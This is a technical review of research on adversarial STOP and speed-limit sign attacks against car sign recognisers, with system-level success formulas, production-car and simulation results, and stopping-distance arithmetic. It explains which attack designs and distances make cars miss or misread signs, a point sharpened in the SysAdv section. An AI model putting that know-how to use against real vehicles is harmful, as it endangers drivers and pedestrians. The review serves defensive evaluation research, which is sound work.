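The 63% applies to any one combination, and the 28 failed combinations could not plausibly all have rates that high. The 18 speed limit combinations failed in all 54 runs, which puts an upper limit of about 5.4% on their average success rate. If many of the attacks had true rates near 50%, some combinations would have succeeded once or twice in three runs, and none of the 30 did. Wang and colleagues are therefore probably right that most of the rates are close to 0% or 100%, although three runs are too few to establish this for a particular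 sign and car.

The successes on C2 are also unlikely to be random lapses. C2 missed the altered STOP sign in six of 18 runs, and all six misses occurred with the same two signs. If the misses had been spread at random over the runs, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,200. The calculation is less convincing if the three runs with each sign were consecutive, because a temporary change in the light could have affected all three.

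Wang and colleagues report that their overall success rate of 6.67% is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.02 in four different tests. They do not say in their discussion which rate they tested it against. A 95% confidence interval is easier to interpret, and two successes in 30 combinations would give one from 0.8% to 22% if the combinations were independent.

But the combinations are not independent, because they share cars and patterns. The same six STOP patterns were tested on two cars, and the same six speed limit patterns on three. An estimate of the share of car models that are vulnerable rests on only four observations, one of them positive, so its interval runs from 0.6% to 81%. Narrowing that interval would require testing more car models, not doing more runs with the same cars.

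More runs would still help to establish the rate for a particular sign. Wang and colleagues spent over two hours on 42 runs with each car, because they had to change the signs by hand and drive back to the start after every run. They estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least 10 hours, and the light would change too much for a fair comparison. But they would not need 30 runs for every sign. At about three minutes per run, ten more runs with one promising sign would take about half an hour.

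### Earlier tests on single cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* describes an earlier test, on a track in Israel's Negev desert. The researchers drove one production car past altered and clean speed limit signs at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour. They recorded the recogniser's output from the CAN bus, the network that carries messages between a car's electronic units, instead of watching the dashboard. They drove several laps over several hours, varying the car's position in the lane as the light changed.

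About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. But the researchers had tested only signs they had already selected for their strength. They had started with about 1,500 designs, tested them on a television screen against another classifier, and kept roughly 100 that scored above 0.9. They then chose a smaller set of these by hand to print. Even if they had printed all 100 and 40 had worked, the proven successes would be less than 3% of the original designs. The true share could be higher, since nobody tested the rejected designs on the car.

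The selection is reasonable for an attacker, who needs only one sign that works. But the 40% is not directly comparable with the 6.67% from Wang and colleagues, who did not screen their patterns on another classifier first.

The two studies also score the same outcome differently. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* counts an attack as failed if the car does not react to the altered sign, on the grounds that ignoring such a sign is a valid way to deal with it. Wang and colleagues would count the same outcome as a success, because the driver does not get the correct limit. The table applies each rule to an altered speed limit sign.

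| Car's output | *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | Rule used by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The correct limit | Failure | Failure |
| The wrong limit that the attacker chose | Success | Success |
| No reaction | Failure | Success |
| Recognition freezes for about a minute | Success | Success, if the correct limit does not appear |

Under the second rule, the 40% could not fall, provided that no frozen system still displayed the correct limit. Ignoring a fake sign is the right response, but these were altered versions of real speed limit signs, and a car that ignores one gives the driver no new limit.

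The freeze was unexpected, and the researchers could not determine its cause. It also complicates the count, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers more than 800 metres in a minute and might pass other test signs while its recogniser is frozen. If the car did not react to one of those signs, that would not be evidence about the sign.

Jia and colleagues tested a new 2021 car that recognised only speed limits. Like the cars in the later study, it displayed a limit only after passing the sign. They altered a 40 sign, once to hide it from the car and once to make the car misread it in any way, and counted each attack as a success because the car did not display 40. This criterion does not distinguish a hidden sign from a misread one.

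The researchers give no success rate or number of runs for the car, but they confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack once. One success in one run is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%. The same applies to a 2024 test on a Tesla. It does not apply to all earlier work, contrary to what Wang and colleagues claim, because the track test in the Negev had several laps.

Jia and colleagues also report a separate driving test, in which their hiding attack succeeded in 96.48% of 824 frames. That test used their own camera and YOLO v5, so the rate does not describe the 2021 car. YOLO v5 detected the sign in the other 29 frames. If those frames were consecutive, a car with a memory might store the sign and display it.

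Wang and colleagues later tested their own copy of this attack on four other cars, with different signs, and it failed on all four. Their setup differed from the original, so these failures do not refute the original result, but they show that one success on one unnamed car was a poor basis for expecting the attack to work on others.

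## How can a car's memory of signs be built into the score?

Some cars remember signs, but averages over frames or distance don't account for this. Wang and colleagues based two scores, SysHA and SysAA, on this memory. Both use ordinary frame results to estimate how often an attack would succeed against such a car.

Wang and colleagues introduce the idea with a road divided into two stretches. If a recogniser detects an altered STOP sign in every frame of one stretch and misses it in every frame of the other, the average hiding rate is 50%. But the car stores the sign during the stretch with detections, so the attack always fails and its system-level success rate is 0%. If an appearing attack works in every frame of one stretch and in none of the other, its average is also 50%, but the car stores the false sign, so the system-level rate is 100%.

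### Deriving the two formulas

Let d be the distance over which the researchers measure the attack, n the number of equal distance bins and v the car's speed. The memory time t is the minimum time the car must detect a sign before storing it, not how long the car then keeps it stored.

In time t the car travels v × t metres, so the approach contains

m = d ÷ (v × t)

memory segments, each of which gives the car one chance to store the sign. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) with a memory time of half a second, a segment is 6.7 metres long and a 30-metre approach contains about 4.5 of them. With six bins of 5 metres, each bin holds m/n, or about 0.75, of a segment.

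A hiding attack has to prevent storage in every segment. Let hᵢ be the share of frames in bin i in which the recogniser misses the sign. If hᵢ is also the chance of getting through one segment there without a stored detection, and if the segments are independent, the chances multiply:

SysHA = h₁^(m/n) × h₂^(m/n) × … × hₙ^(m/n)

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. With aᵢ as the share of frames in bin i in which the recogniser reports the false sign,

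SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)^(m/n) × (1 − a₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − aₙ)^(m/n)

In the two-bin example, one factor in each product is zero. SysHA is therefore 0% and SysAA 100%, whatever the speed and memory time.

The hiding formula simplifies to SysHA = Gᵐ, where G is the geometric mean of the bin rates (the nth root of their product). A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average and falls well below it when the rates are uneven, so one bin with a low rate can ruin a hiding attack.

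The invented drive used earlier to compare averaging rules had hiding rates of 100%, 80% and 20% in its three 10-metre bins, an average of 66.7%. At 30 miles per hour, its SysHA is 6.5% for a memory time of half a second and about 25% for one second. Starting one bin earlier raised the average to 75% but would leave SysHA unchanged, because the extra bin's hiding rate of 100% multiplies the product by 1. Including distant frames in which the recogniser would have missed the sign even without an attack therefore doesn't raise the score.

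### How far the scores move from the average

When all bins have the same rate f, the formulas reduce to SysHA = fᵐ and SysAA = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. The table uses five segments.

| Frame success rate in every bin | SysHA | SysAA | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 41 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 83.2% | 83 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% | 94 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 99.8% | 83 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 100.0% | 41 |

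The 50% row shows the largest possible gap between hiding and appearing for uniform rates and five segments. The gap shrinks as the rate approaches 0% or 100%, and also with fewer segments. With two segments, a rate of 50% gives 25% for hiding and 75% for appearing.

With five segments, a hiding attack must work in about 87% of frames to succeed on half of all approaches, and in about 98% to succeed on nine out of ten. An appearing attack reaches a 50% system-level success rate when it works in only about 13% of frames.

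The same arithmetic applies to defences. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hiding attacks only has to restore detection in one segment, while a defence against appearing attacks has to work in all of them. If a hiding attack has a 95% chance of succeeding in each of five segments, its SysHA is 77%. A defence that lowers the chance to 20% in just one segment cuts SysHA to 16%.

### One attack at 30 miles per hour

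Wang and colleagues applied the scores to printed STOP sign attacks that they measured outdoors from 0 to 30 metres. They label the detector attack by Eykholt and colleagues RP2, the attacks by Zhao and colleagues SIB, and the attack by Jia and colleagues FTE.

RP2 hid the sign from YOLO v2, the detector it was designed for, in 56.8% of frames on average. The rates varied between bins, and their geometric mean is only about 43%. At 30 miles per hour, this gives the following scores.

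| Memory time | Segments in 30 m | SysHA for RP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 8.9 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 s | 4.5 | 2% |
| 0.75 s | 3.0 | 8% |
| 1 s | 2.2 | 15% |

If RP2 had worked equally well in all bins, with the same average of 56.8%, the scores would have been 8% at half a second and 28% at one second. Much of the loss therefore comes from RP2's uneven success across bins.

The published SysHA for RP2, 6.6%, is an average over 20 memory times from 0.05 to 1 second and three speeds (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour). Wang and colleagues average over memory times because those of the production cars are unknown, except that three of the four cars stored a sign after seeing it for one second. They give the three speeds as the most common limits on roads with STOP signs.

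The 60 combinations give scores from almost zero to about 20%. In the half with memory times up to 0.5 seconds, every score is below 4%, so the longer times account for most of the average. A car has only one memory time, and for RP2 a single measurement of it would be more informative than the average. With a memory time of one second, the attack would succeed more than twice as often as the published figure indicates, while with a quarter of a second it would almost never succeed.

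The formula also assumes a steady speed, although a driver who has seen a STOP sign will brake. If the car slows evenly over the last 30 metres and stops at the sign, the approach takes twice as long and contains twice as many segments. For a uniform frame rate of 50% and a memory time of half a second, this cuts SysHA from 4.5% to 0.2%. But a driver who is already braking hardly needs the display, so a steady speed is a reasonable assumption for the more dangerous case, where the driver has missed the sign.

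### Old attacks under the new score

The table compares average per-frame success rates with SysHA for the three hiding attacks. The white-box columns give results on the detector that each original paper attacked. The transfer columns give averages over six other public detectors, three one-stage and three two-stage.

| Attack | White-box frame rate | White-box SysHA | Transfer frame rate | Transfer SysHA |
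|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

All three white-box rates fall by at least 42 percentage points, and only SIB keeps a substantial score. Wang and colleagues conclude that there may be no grounds for calling these attacks effective at the system level, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

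That conclusion is less secure for FTE than for the other two attacks. In the earlier reproduction check, the copies of RP2 and SIB scored close to the rates in the table, but the copy of FTE scored 98.7%, about twice the 47.5% here. Something other than memory must have halved FTE's per-frame success rate, perhaps a difference in signs or distances. With a uniform per-frame success rate of 98.7%, FTE's SysHA at 30 miles per hour would be about 94% for a memory time of half a second.

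In the table, RP2 and FTE also have higher SysHA scores on the six unfamiliar detectors than on the detectors they were designed for, even though their frame rates are lower on the unfamiliar ones. This is probably because the transfer scores were calculated by finding SysHA for each detector first and then averaging the results.

Suppose an attack hides the sign from one detector in every frame and from five others in 31% of frames. The average success rate per frame is 42.5%, and putting that average into the formula gives a SysHA of about 2% at 30 miles per hour and half a second. Calculating SysHA for each detector and then averaging gives about 17%, nearly all of it from the one vulnerable detector. The published averages show the same pattern. If RP2's average transfer rates in the six distance bins (36.4%, 32.0%, 29.6%, 46.0%, 61.3% and 50.0%, from near to far) belonged to a single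 detector, the SysHA over all speeds and memory times would be about 4%, compared with the published 14.5%.

A transfer score of 14.5% may therefore mean that one or two detectors miss the sign on most approaches and the others hardly ever do, which is how the production cars behaved. It could also mean that each detector misses the sign on about one approach in seven. Listing the scores of the six detectors separately would show which is true.

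Wang and colleagues consider the average transfer SysHA of 12.6% similar to the 6.67% success rate on production cars, and suggest that memory may be a major factor in the cars' resistance. But they calculated their scores for speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour, while the cars drove at 5. At 5 miles per hour, even a memory time of one second gives more than 13 segments in 30 metres, and bin rates with a geometric mean of 43% would produce a SysHA of about 0.001%. The formula predicts success at that speed only for attacks that hide the sign in nearly every frame, so the similarity between the two figures is weak evidence that the formula works.

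### When appearing attacks overtake hiding attacks

Zhao and colleagues designed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. The hiding attack succeeds in a larger share of frames, but the appearing attack does better on the system-level score.

| Setting | Hiding, frame rate | Appearing, frame rate | Hiding, SysHA | Appearing, SysAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 87.1% | 29.1% | 45.1% | 87.6% |
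| Transfer | 38.9% | 31.7% | 12.4% | 64.2% |

In the white-box setting, the hiding attack works in three times as many frames as the appearing attack, but it is about half as likely to succeed against a car with a memory. In the transfer setting, the appearing attack's score is five times the hiding attack's.

The size of the transfer gap depends on the frame rates, which vary between studies. Ma and colleagues digitally pasted Zhao and colleagues' appearing patterns onto 1,000 backgrounds. The detector the patterns were designed for reported a STOP sign in 98.6% of cases, but seven other detectors did so in only 0.5% to 20.4%, averaging about 5%. A uniform rate of 5% gives a SysAA of roughly 30% at 30 miles per hour, averaged over the 20 memory times. That is less than half of 64.2%, but still more than the hiding attack's 12.4%.

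Much of that 30% comes from very short memory times. With a memory time of 0.05 seconds, the car's approach to the sign is divided into about 45 segments, and a pattern that works in 5% of frames scores about 90%. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary false alarms. If a recogniser reported a STOP sign in 1% of frames that showed only a plain poster, the poster's SysAA would be 36%. A high SysAA therefore means little unless researchers also publish the score for an unoptimised pattern of the same size.

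The verdict on a new design can also depend on which of the two scores is used. Zhao and colleagues proposed a nested pattern for appearing attacks, with an inner part that works at close range and an outer part that works from farther away. Wang and colleagues later printed an RP2 appearing pattern with and without nesting and measured how often the detector reported a STOP sign.

| Distance | Without nesting | With nesting |
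|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m | 86.8% | 100% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 100% |
| 10 to 15 m | 64.7% | 100% |
| 15 to 20 m | 66.9% | 88.3% |
| 20 to 25 m | 19.5% | 25.8% |
| Average | 67.6% | 82.8% |
| SysAA | 98.2% | 100% |

They describe the rise in the average as a 22% relative improvement, which is 15.2 percentage points in absolute terms. In SysAA the gain is only 1.8 points, so they call the practical value of such sophisticated designs very low.

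That conclusion is fair if the question is only whether the car will display a false sign at all. But the nested design was meant to make the attack work from farther away, and a detection at 3 metres counts as much towards SysAA as one at 25. The distance matters if the car acts on the sign. Ma and colleagues compared their own attack, DiffSign, with the appearing attack of Zhao and colleagues in ten simulated drives. DiffSign made the vehicle stop every time, and the older attack never did. They attribute the difference mainly to range. In a physical comparison on one detector, the older attack began to work at about 15 metres and DiffSign at up to 30.

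The nesting results also show that the published scores do not come from the simple formula alone. Without nesting, the pattern succeeds in 100% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the factor for that bin is zero and the formula gives a SysAA of 100%. The published value is 98.2%. For RP2's hiding attack, the formula averaged over the 60 combinations gives about 5%, but the published value is 6.6%.

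The likely cause is how segments that span several bins are handled. At 30 miles per hour and a memory time of one second, a segment is 13.4 metres long and covers parts of at least three 5-metre bins. If the researchers average the bin rates within each segment before multiplying, the perfect bin is averaged with weaker neighbours and SysAA drops below 100%. Averaging also raises SysHA, because a weak bin no longer counts in full. This would explain the direction of both discrepancies. They are small compared with the fall from 56.8% to 6.6%, but anyone who uses the scores should publish the code or the exact rule.

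### Is a hiding attack always harder?

Wang and colleagues state as a theorem that SysAA is at least as high as SysHA when both attacks have the same frame rates. Their published proof expands the products in a way that is valid only if m/n is 1, meaning each bin holds exactly one memory segment. The theorem is still true for any m of at least 1, and comparing geometric and arithmetic means proves it.

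Let A be the ordinary average of the bin rates fᵢ, G their geometric mean, and H the geometric mean of the failure rates 1 − fᵢ. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so G ≤ A and H ≤ 1 − A. Adding the two gives

G + H ≤ 1

G and H lie between 0 and 1, so raising them to a power m of at least 1 cannot increase them. It follows that Gᵐ + Hᵐ ≤ 1, which rearranges to

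Gᵐ ≤ 1 − Hᵐ

The left side is SysHA and the right side is SysAA.

The condition on m is necessary. If m were 0.5, the car would pass the whole measured distance in half the time it needs to store a sign. With a uniform rate of 50%, the formulas would still give a SysHA of 71% and a SysAA of 29%, but these values would have no sensible meaning. In the 60 combinations the researchers used, m is never below 1.9.

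The theorem compares attacks that succeed in the same share of frames, so a hiding attack can still score higher than a weaker appearing attack. Over five segments, for example, a hiding attack that works in 99% of frames has a SysHA of 95%, while an appearing attack that works in 10% has a SysAA of 41%.

### What if the segments are not independent?

Multiplying the segment rates assumes that the results in different segments are independent. They probably are not, for the same reason that neighbouring frames are not separate trials.

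Without the assumption, the segment rates fix only a range. Let pⱼ be the chance that the attack works in segment j. For hiding,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ chance of success in all segments ≤ lowest pⱼ

and for appearing,

highest pⱼ ≤ chance of success in at least one segment ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₘ)

If an attack has a 50% success rate in each of five segments, its hiding success can be anywhere from 0% to 50% and its appearing success anywhere from 50% to 100%. Treating the segments as independent gives 3.1% and 96.9%, each close to one end of its range. If the attack works throughout half of all drives and never in the rest, both true values are 50%.

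The range is narrower for strong hiding attacks. With a rate of 90% in each of five segments, the true value lies between 50% and 90%, and SysHA is 59%.

If segments tend to succeed or fail together (positive correlation), an attack is more likely to hide the sign throughout a drive and less likely to make a false sign appear at any point. SysHA then underestimates the success of hiding attacks, and SysAA overestimates the success of appearing attacks. The production car tests are consistent with strong correlation, since each combination of attack, car and sign gave the same result in all three of its runs.

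*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested patches on driving models that combine images with language and found that failures lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average. It describes failures of three seconds or more, which would cover several memory segments even with a memory time of one second. These models are not sign recognisers, so the durations may not carry over, but they are some indirect evidence against assuming that adjacent segments are independent.

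### Does a frame average measure the chance of being remembered?

The formulas also use the share of hidden frames in a bin as the chance that the car does not store the sign in one segment. These are different quantities, and how they relate depends on the car's storage rule, which no manufacturer has published.

A half-second segment at 20 frames per second has ten frames. The table shows how much the result for such a segment could vary if an attack hides the sign in half of all frames.

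| What the car needs to store the sign | Chance that one segment passes without storage | Chance for five segments |
|---|---|---|
| One detection, frames independent | 0.1% | Practically 0% |
| Six detections out of ten, frames independent | 62% | 9.4% |
| Ten detections out of ten, frames independent | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Any of these rules, but all ten frames have the same result | 50% | 3.1% |

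Only the bottom row gives the SysHA value. The formula in effect assumes that all frames within a segment give the same result and that results from separate segments are unrelated. In real drives, neighbouring frames probably give very similar results, and the similarity fades gradually as frames get further apart.

Researchers who keep the frame-by-frame record can avoid both assumptions by replaying each drive under a stated storage rule, such as "store the sign after half a second of unbroken detection", and counting the drives on which the car never stores the sign. In the invented drive, the longest run of detections is the last 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds. A car with a memory time of half a second would store the sign about 2 metres before passing it, so the attack would fail. If the memory time were one second, the car would never store the sign and the attack would succeed. SysHA gives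 6.5% and about 25% for these two cases because averaging within bins discards the order of the frames.

A replay gives one yes-or-no result per drive, so it needs many drives. SysHA is still useful for older papers that published only bin rates, as long as readers treat its result as a rough estimate.

### Use in later work

Ma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study that introduced the scores, apply the memory idea to DiffSign. They claim 100% system-level success at night based on an average frame success rate of 47.8%, but that average alone isn't enough to support the claim. If the rate were the same at all distances, SysAA at 30 miles per hour over 30 metres would be about 77% for a memory time of one second and 95% for half a second. Uneven rates with the same average would give a higher score, and DiffSign did work better at close range. The formula would give exactly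 100% if at least one bin had a perfect rate.

DiffSign was also tested on two production cars, with a false 5 km/h speed limit on one and a false "Children Crossing" sign on the other. The researchers drove past each pattern ten times in each position, moved the car away after every run to clear its memory, and counted a success when the false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen. The overall success rate was 97%.

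This is good evidence that appearing attacks can work on real cars, but it is a weak test of SysAA. On a sunny day, YOLO v5 had reported the false speed limit in 97.7% of frames. An attack that works in so many frames should succeed whether or not the car has a memory. A better test would use a pattern that works in 20% or 30% of frames, because the formula predicts that such a pattern will succeed much more often on cars that store signs than on cars that do not.

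Other recent papers still report success by frame or distance. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) places displays with near-infrared LEDs in front of signs and gives separate success rates for 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. SysHA and SysAA take rates by distance as input, but neither formula covers attacks that change how a classifier labels a sign, as this one does.

### Why misclassification has no agreed formula

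Under a hiding or appearing attack, the car either stores the sign or does not in each segment. Under a misclassification attack, the car may store the wrong type in one segment and the correct type in another, so the outcome depends on which type it keeps.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two designs. If a later reading does not override a stored one, the result in the farthest segment determines whether the attack succeeds. If it does override, the result in the nearest segment determines success for speed limits, because the display shows a limit only as the car passes the sign. For STOP signs, the display may alternate between the right and the wrong sign or show both, so researchers would first have to define what counts as success from the driver's point of view. Wang and colleagues leave these questions to future work because answering them requires new experiments on cars.

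The score depends heavily on the design. Suppose a car's approach to a sign has two segments. In the far segment, the car has an 80% chance of reading the wrong speed limit that the attacker chose, a 10% chance of reading the correct limit and a 10% chance of reading nothing. In the near segment, the chances are 20%, 70% and 10%. The attack's average success rate over the two segments is 50%.

Without overriding, the attack succeeds if the far reading is wrong, or if the car reads nothing there and the near reading is wrong:

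0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 82%

With overriding, the near reading takes precedence:

0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 28%

Real attacks can work better from far away than up close. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, a 20-centimetre display had high success rates at all tested distances, but a 10-centimetre one was similarly effective only at 10 metres or more. The smaller display might do as well as the larger one on a car that keeps its first reading. But if the car updates its reading as it approaches the sign, the correct limit could replace the false one in the last few metres.

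A single average over a drive cannot show whether an attack would fool a car that remembers signs. Zimmer and colleagues drove past a STOP sign that their infrared pattern caused to be misread as a speed limit in most frames. On a car with a memory, the result would have depended on whether the misreadings came at the start or the end of the approach.

Some recognisers also smooth their labels before displaying them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates a recogniser on automotive hardware, scores these smoothed labels instead of the raw output for each frame. It also measures the flip rate, the share of pairs of consecutive observations of the same physical sign in which the label changes, counting only signs with at least five observations.

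If the flip rate under attack is zero, the car reads the same sign type throughout, so the override rule makes no difference. If the flip rate is low, the rule may still matter. A sign with 60 observations has 59 consecutive pairs, so a single change from the wrong limit to the correct one gives a flip rate of only 1.7%. If that change comes just before the car passes the sign, it may determine which limit the driver sees.

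## Does a misread sign make the vehicle break a traffic rule?

A detection 2 metres from a STOP sign comes too late for the car to stop, but it lowers a hiding attack's SysHA as much as a detection at 30 metres. To find out whether an attack makes a vehicle break a traffic rule, researchers have to follow its effect through tracking, planning and braking.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

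A tracker uses two thresholds. It starts a track once the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes the track after R consecutive frames without a detection, so brief misses don't end it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), by a different team from the one behind the FTE attack on signs, cites recommended values of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

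To make the tracker drop an object it already follows, an attacker has to hide the object from the detector for 60 frames in a row. One detection restarts the count, so even an attack that hides the object in 59 of every 60 frames (98.3%) can fail. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on a detector needs a success rate above 98% to affect tracking, a rate no published attack had reached.

That requirement is too strict for a sign the car has not yet detected. The tracker needs six consecutive detections to start a track, so the attacker only has to prevent such a run until it is too late to brake. If an attack hides the sign in half of all frames, and the frames are independent, the tracker will fail to start a track within two seconds about 63% of the time. Deleting an existing track is much harder, and it may be impossible on production cars that keep a sign in memory until they pass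 it.

In their 2023 simulation study, Wang and colleagues score what the car finally does as

violation rate = runs in which the car passes the stop line ÷ all runs

Like a rate computed over frames, this rate needs a baseline measured with unaltered signs, because a car whose detector has too short a range will run those signs too. For appearing attacks, Ma and colleagues instead measure the share of simulated runs in which the car stops for a false sign.

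### How much road does a stop take?

A car that travels at speed v covers v × t metres during a reaction time t. It then brakes. With a constant deceleration a, its speed falls evenly to zero in v ÷ a seconds, so its average speed is v ÷ 2 and it covers v² ÷ (2a) metres. Together,

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

The simulated car in the 2023 study could brake at up to 6.0 metres per second squared (m/s²). At that rate, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, covers about 15 metres between braking and stopping (13.4² ÷ (2 × 6.0)). The study also tested a gentler rate of 3.4 m/s². *SAFETY 1N NUM3ERS*, a fact sheet from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives a typical human driver's reaction time as 1.5 seconds, half to perceive the danger and half to decide and move a foot to the brake.

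| Speed | Braking at 6.0 m/s², no reaction time | Braking at 3.4 m/s², no reaction time | Braking at 6.0 m/s² after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 18.4 m | 27.2 m |
| 30 mph | 15.0 m | 26.5 m | 35.1 m |
| 35 mph | 20.4 m | 36.0 m | 43.9 m |

An automated car also takes time to react. If its tracker requires four consecutive detections at 20 frames per second, a car moving at 30 miles per hour travels another 2.7 metres before it can respond.

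Some attacks target this delay. *SlowPerception* (2024) slows down the car's perception software, and its tests include simulated approaches to a STOP sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. Across these and a lane-changing scenario, the attack caused a violation or a collision in 97% of runs on average. A hiding rate could miss such an attack because the detector may still find the sign, but too late.

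However, a car can brake late and still obey the sign. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), altered STOP signs delayed automatic braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. If a car travelling at 30 miles per hour would normally detect the sign at 40 metres and needs 15 metres to stop, it can detect the sign almost 1.9 seconds late and still stop at the line.

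### Five attacks without a violation

Wang and colleagues combined real recordings with a simulated car. They printed full-size altered STOP signs, stood them beside a road on sunny days, and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine stretches, most of them 5 metres long, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch. They calculated each detection rate from at least 400 frames.

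The car then drove through a simulated San Francisco in SVL, another driving simulator. SVL reported the position of every STOP sign, and the researchers randomly deleted these reports at the rate they had measured for that distance. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames in one stretch, each report there had a 60% chance of being deleted. The remaining reports went to a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

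The researchers tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed from different starting positions. None of the attacks caused a violation at speeds where the car reliably obeyed the clean sign. The table compares this result with the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. The clean rates are averages of the published detection rates over the same nine stretches.

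| Attack and detector | Altered sign missed | Clean sign missed | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues stress that an attack with a per-frame success rate above 70% had no effect on the driving. Much of this contrast disappears when the results are compared with those for the clean sign. YOLO v2 never found the clean sign beyond 20 metres, so RP2's success rate includes five stretches where the attack had almost no detections to prevent. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

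The attacks also had little effect at the distances that mattered for braking. SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3 in every frame beyond 25 metres, but the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car at 30 miles per hour needs 15 metres to brake, so the tracker registered the sign in time. The test of SIB on Faster R-CNN was weaker than the others because the researchers used a different trained copy of that detector from the one SIB was designed to attack.

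### Two design faults and the effect of SysAdv

Wang and colleagues trace the failures to two faults in the design of earlier attacks. Designers gave every apparent size of the sign equal weight, but at a steady speed a car's camera records far more frames in which the sign is small, because the sign appears to grow slowly at a distance and quickly up close. Designers also chose the range of sizes without considering the car's braking distance. Once the car is closer to the sign than that, hiding the sign can no longer change whether the car stops in time.

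The researchers' method, SysAdv, corrects both faults and can be added to existing attacks. The original patterns caused no violations in any setting in the table below, which gives the violation rates with SysAdv. A dash marks speeds the researchers left out because the car did not always obey the clean sign.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
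| FTE, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. The 10% came from a version with an additional change to the pattern, and the ordinary SysAdv version scored 0% there. Correcting only the weighting gave an average of 20%, and correcting only the range gave 28%. Most of both averages came from RP2, for which either correction was almost enough on its own. The averages across the other five settings were 6% and 14%, respectively.

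The frame averages rose much less, from 55% to 74% over the three combinations. SysAdv's FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 62.3% of frames, a lower share than the original RP2 pattern achieved on YOLO v2. It still made the car run the sign in most runs at 30 miles per hour and in all of them at 35, because of where the frames with the hidden sign were.

| Speed | Braking distance | Frames hidden just before braking must start | Violation rate |
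|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 4.3% (10 to 15 m) | 0% |
| 30 mph | 15.0 m | 47.2% (15 to 20 m) | 80% |
| 35 mph | 20.4 m | 93.4% (20 to 25 m) | 100% |

Every row uses the same printed sign, the ordinary SysAdv version. A faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the pattern works better. A violation rate therefore means little without the speed, and a rate averaged over several speeds depends on which speeds the researchers picked.

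At least one earlier attack did work on the same simulated car. When Wang and colleagues replaced the sign with a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt printed with a pattern that hides people from detectors, the car collided in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and about 82% with the SysAdv version. The zeros for STOP signs are therefore unlikely to be due to the pipeline stopping the car even when the detector misses something.

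### The 15-metre and 36-metre marks

In *WIP: Adversarial Object-Evasion Attack Detection in Autonomous Driving Contexts*, Li, Dai and Xiong (2024) looked at how well detectors found altered objects as a car approached, and marked two stopping distances on their graphs for a speed of 30 miles per hour. The first, 15 metres, is the automated car's braking distance from the 2023 study. The second, about 36 metres, is a human driver's stopping distance including reaction time, for which they cite NHTSA.

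Nearly the whole gap between the marks comes from reaction time. In 1.5 seconds, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 20 metres, which leaves 16 of the 36 metres for braking. By the formula, stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 5.7 m/s², close to the automated car's 6.0. The size of the gap therefore depends on the reaction time assumed for the driver. The Georgia Department of Driver Services, in *2.6 Controlling Speed*, allows an alert driver 1¾ seconds for perception alone, during which a car at this speed travels more than 23 metres.

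Li and colleagues ran their tests in CARLA, on the map of a small town at noon on a sunny day. At each of three locations, they tested a clean STOP sign, one altered with the RP2 pattern, and one altered with ShapeShifter, an attack designed for Faster R-CNN. The car approached each version at each location ten times with each of two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, starting 50 metres away and driving at a steady 30 miles per hour. They also tested pedestrians and other vehicles in the same way.

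In most cases, both detectors found the STOP sign from 25 to 5 metres away, with an average confidence of about 0.8. They did about equally well on the clean and altered signs. Detection dropped off in the last 5 metres, which is too close to matter for stopping. Results varied across the three locations, and the detectors generally did best on the STOP sign at the second.

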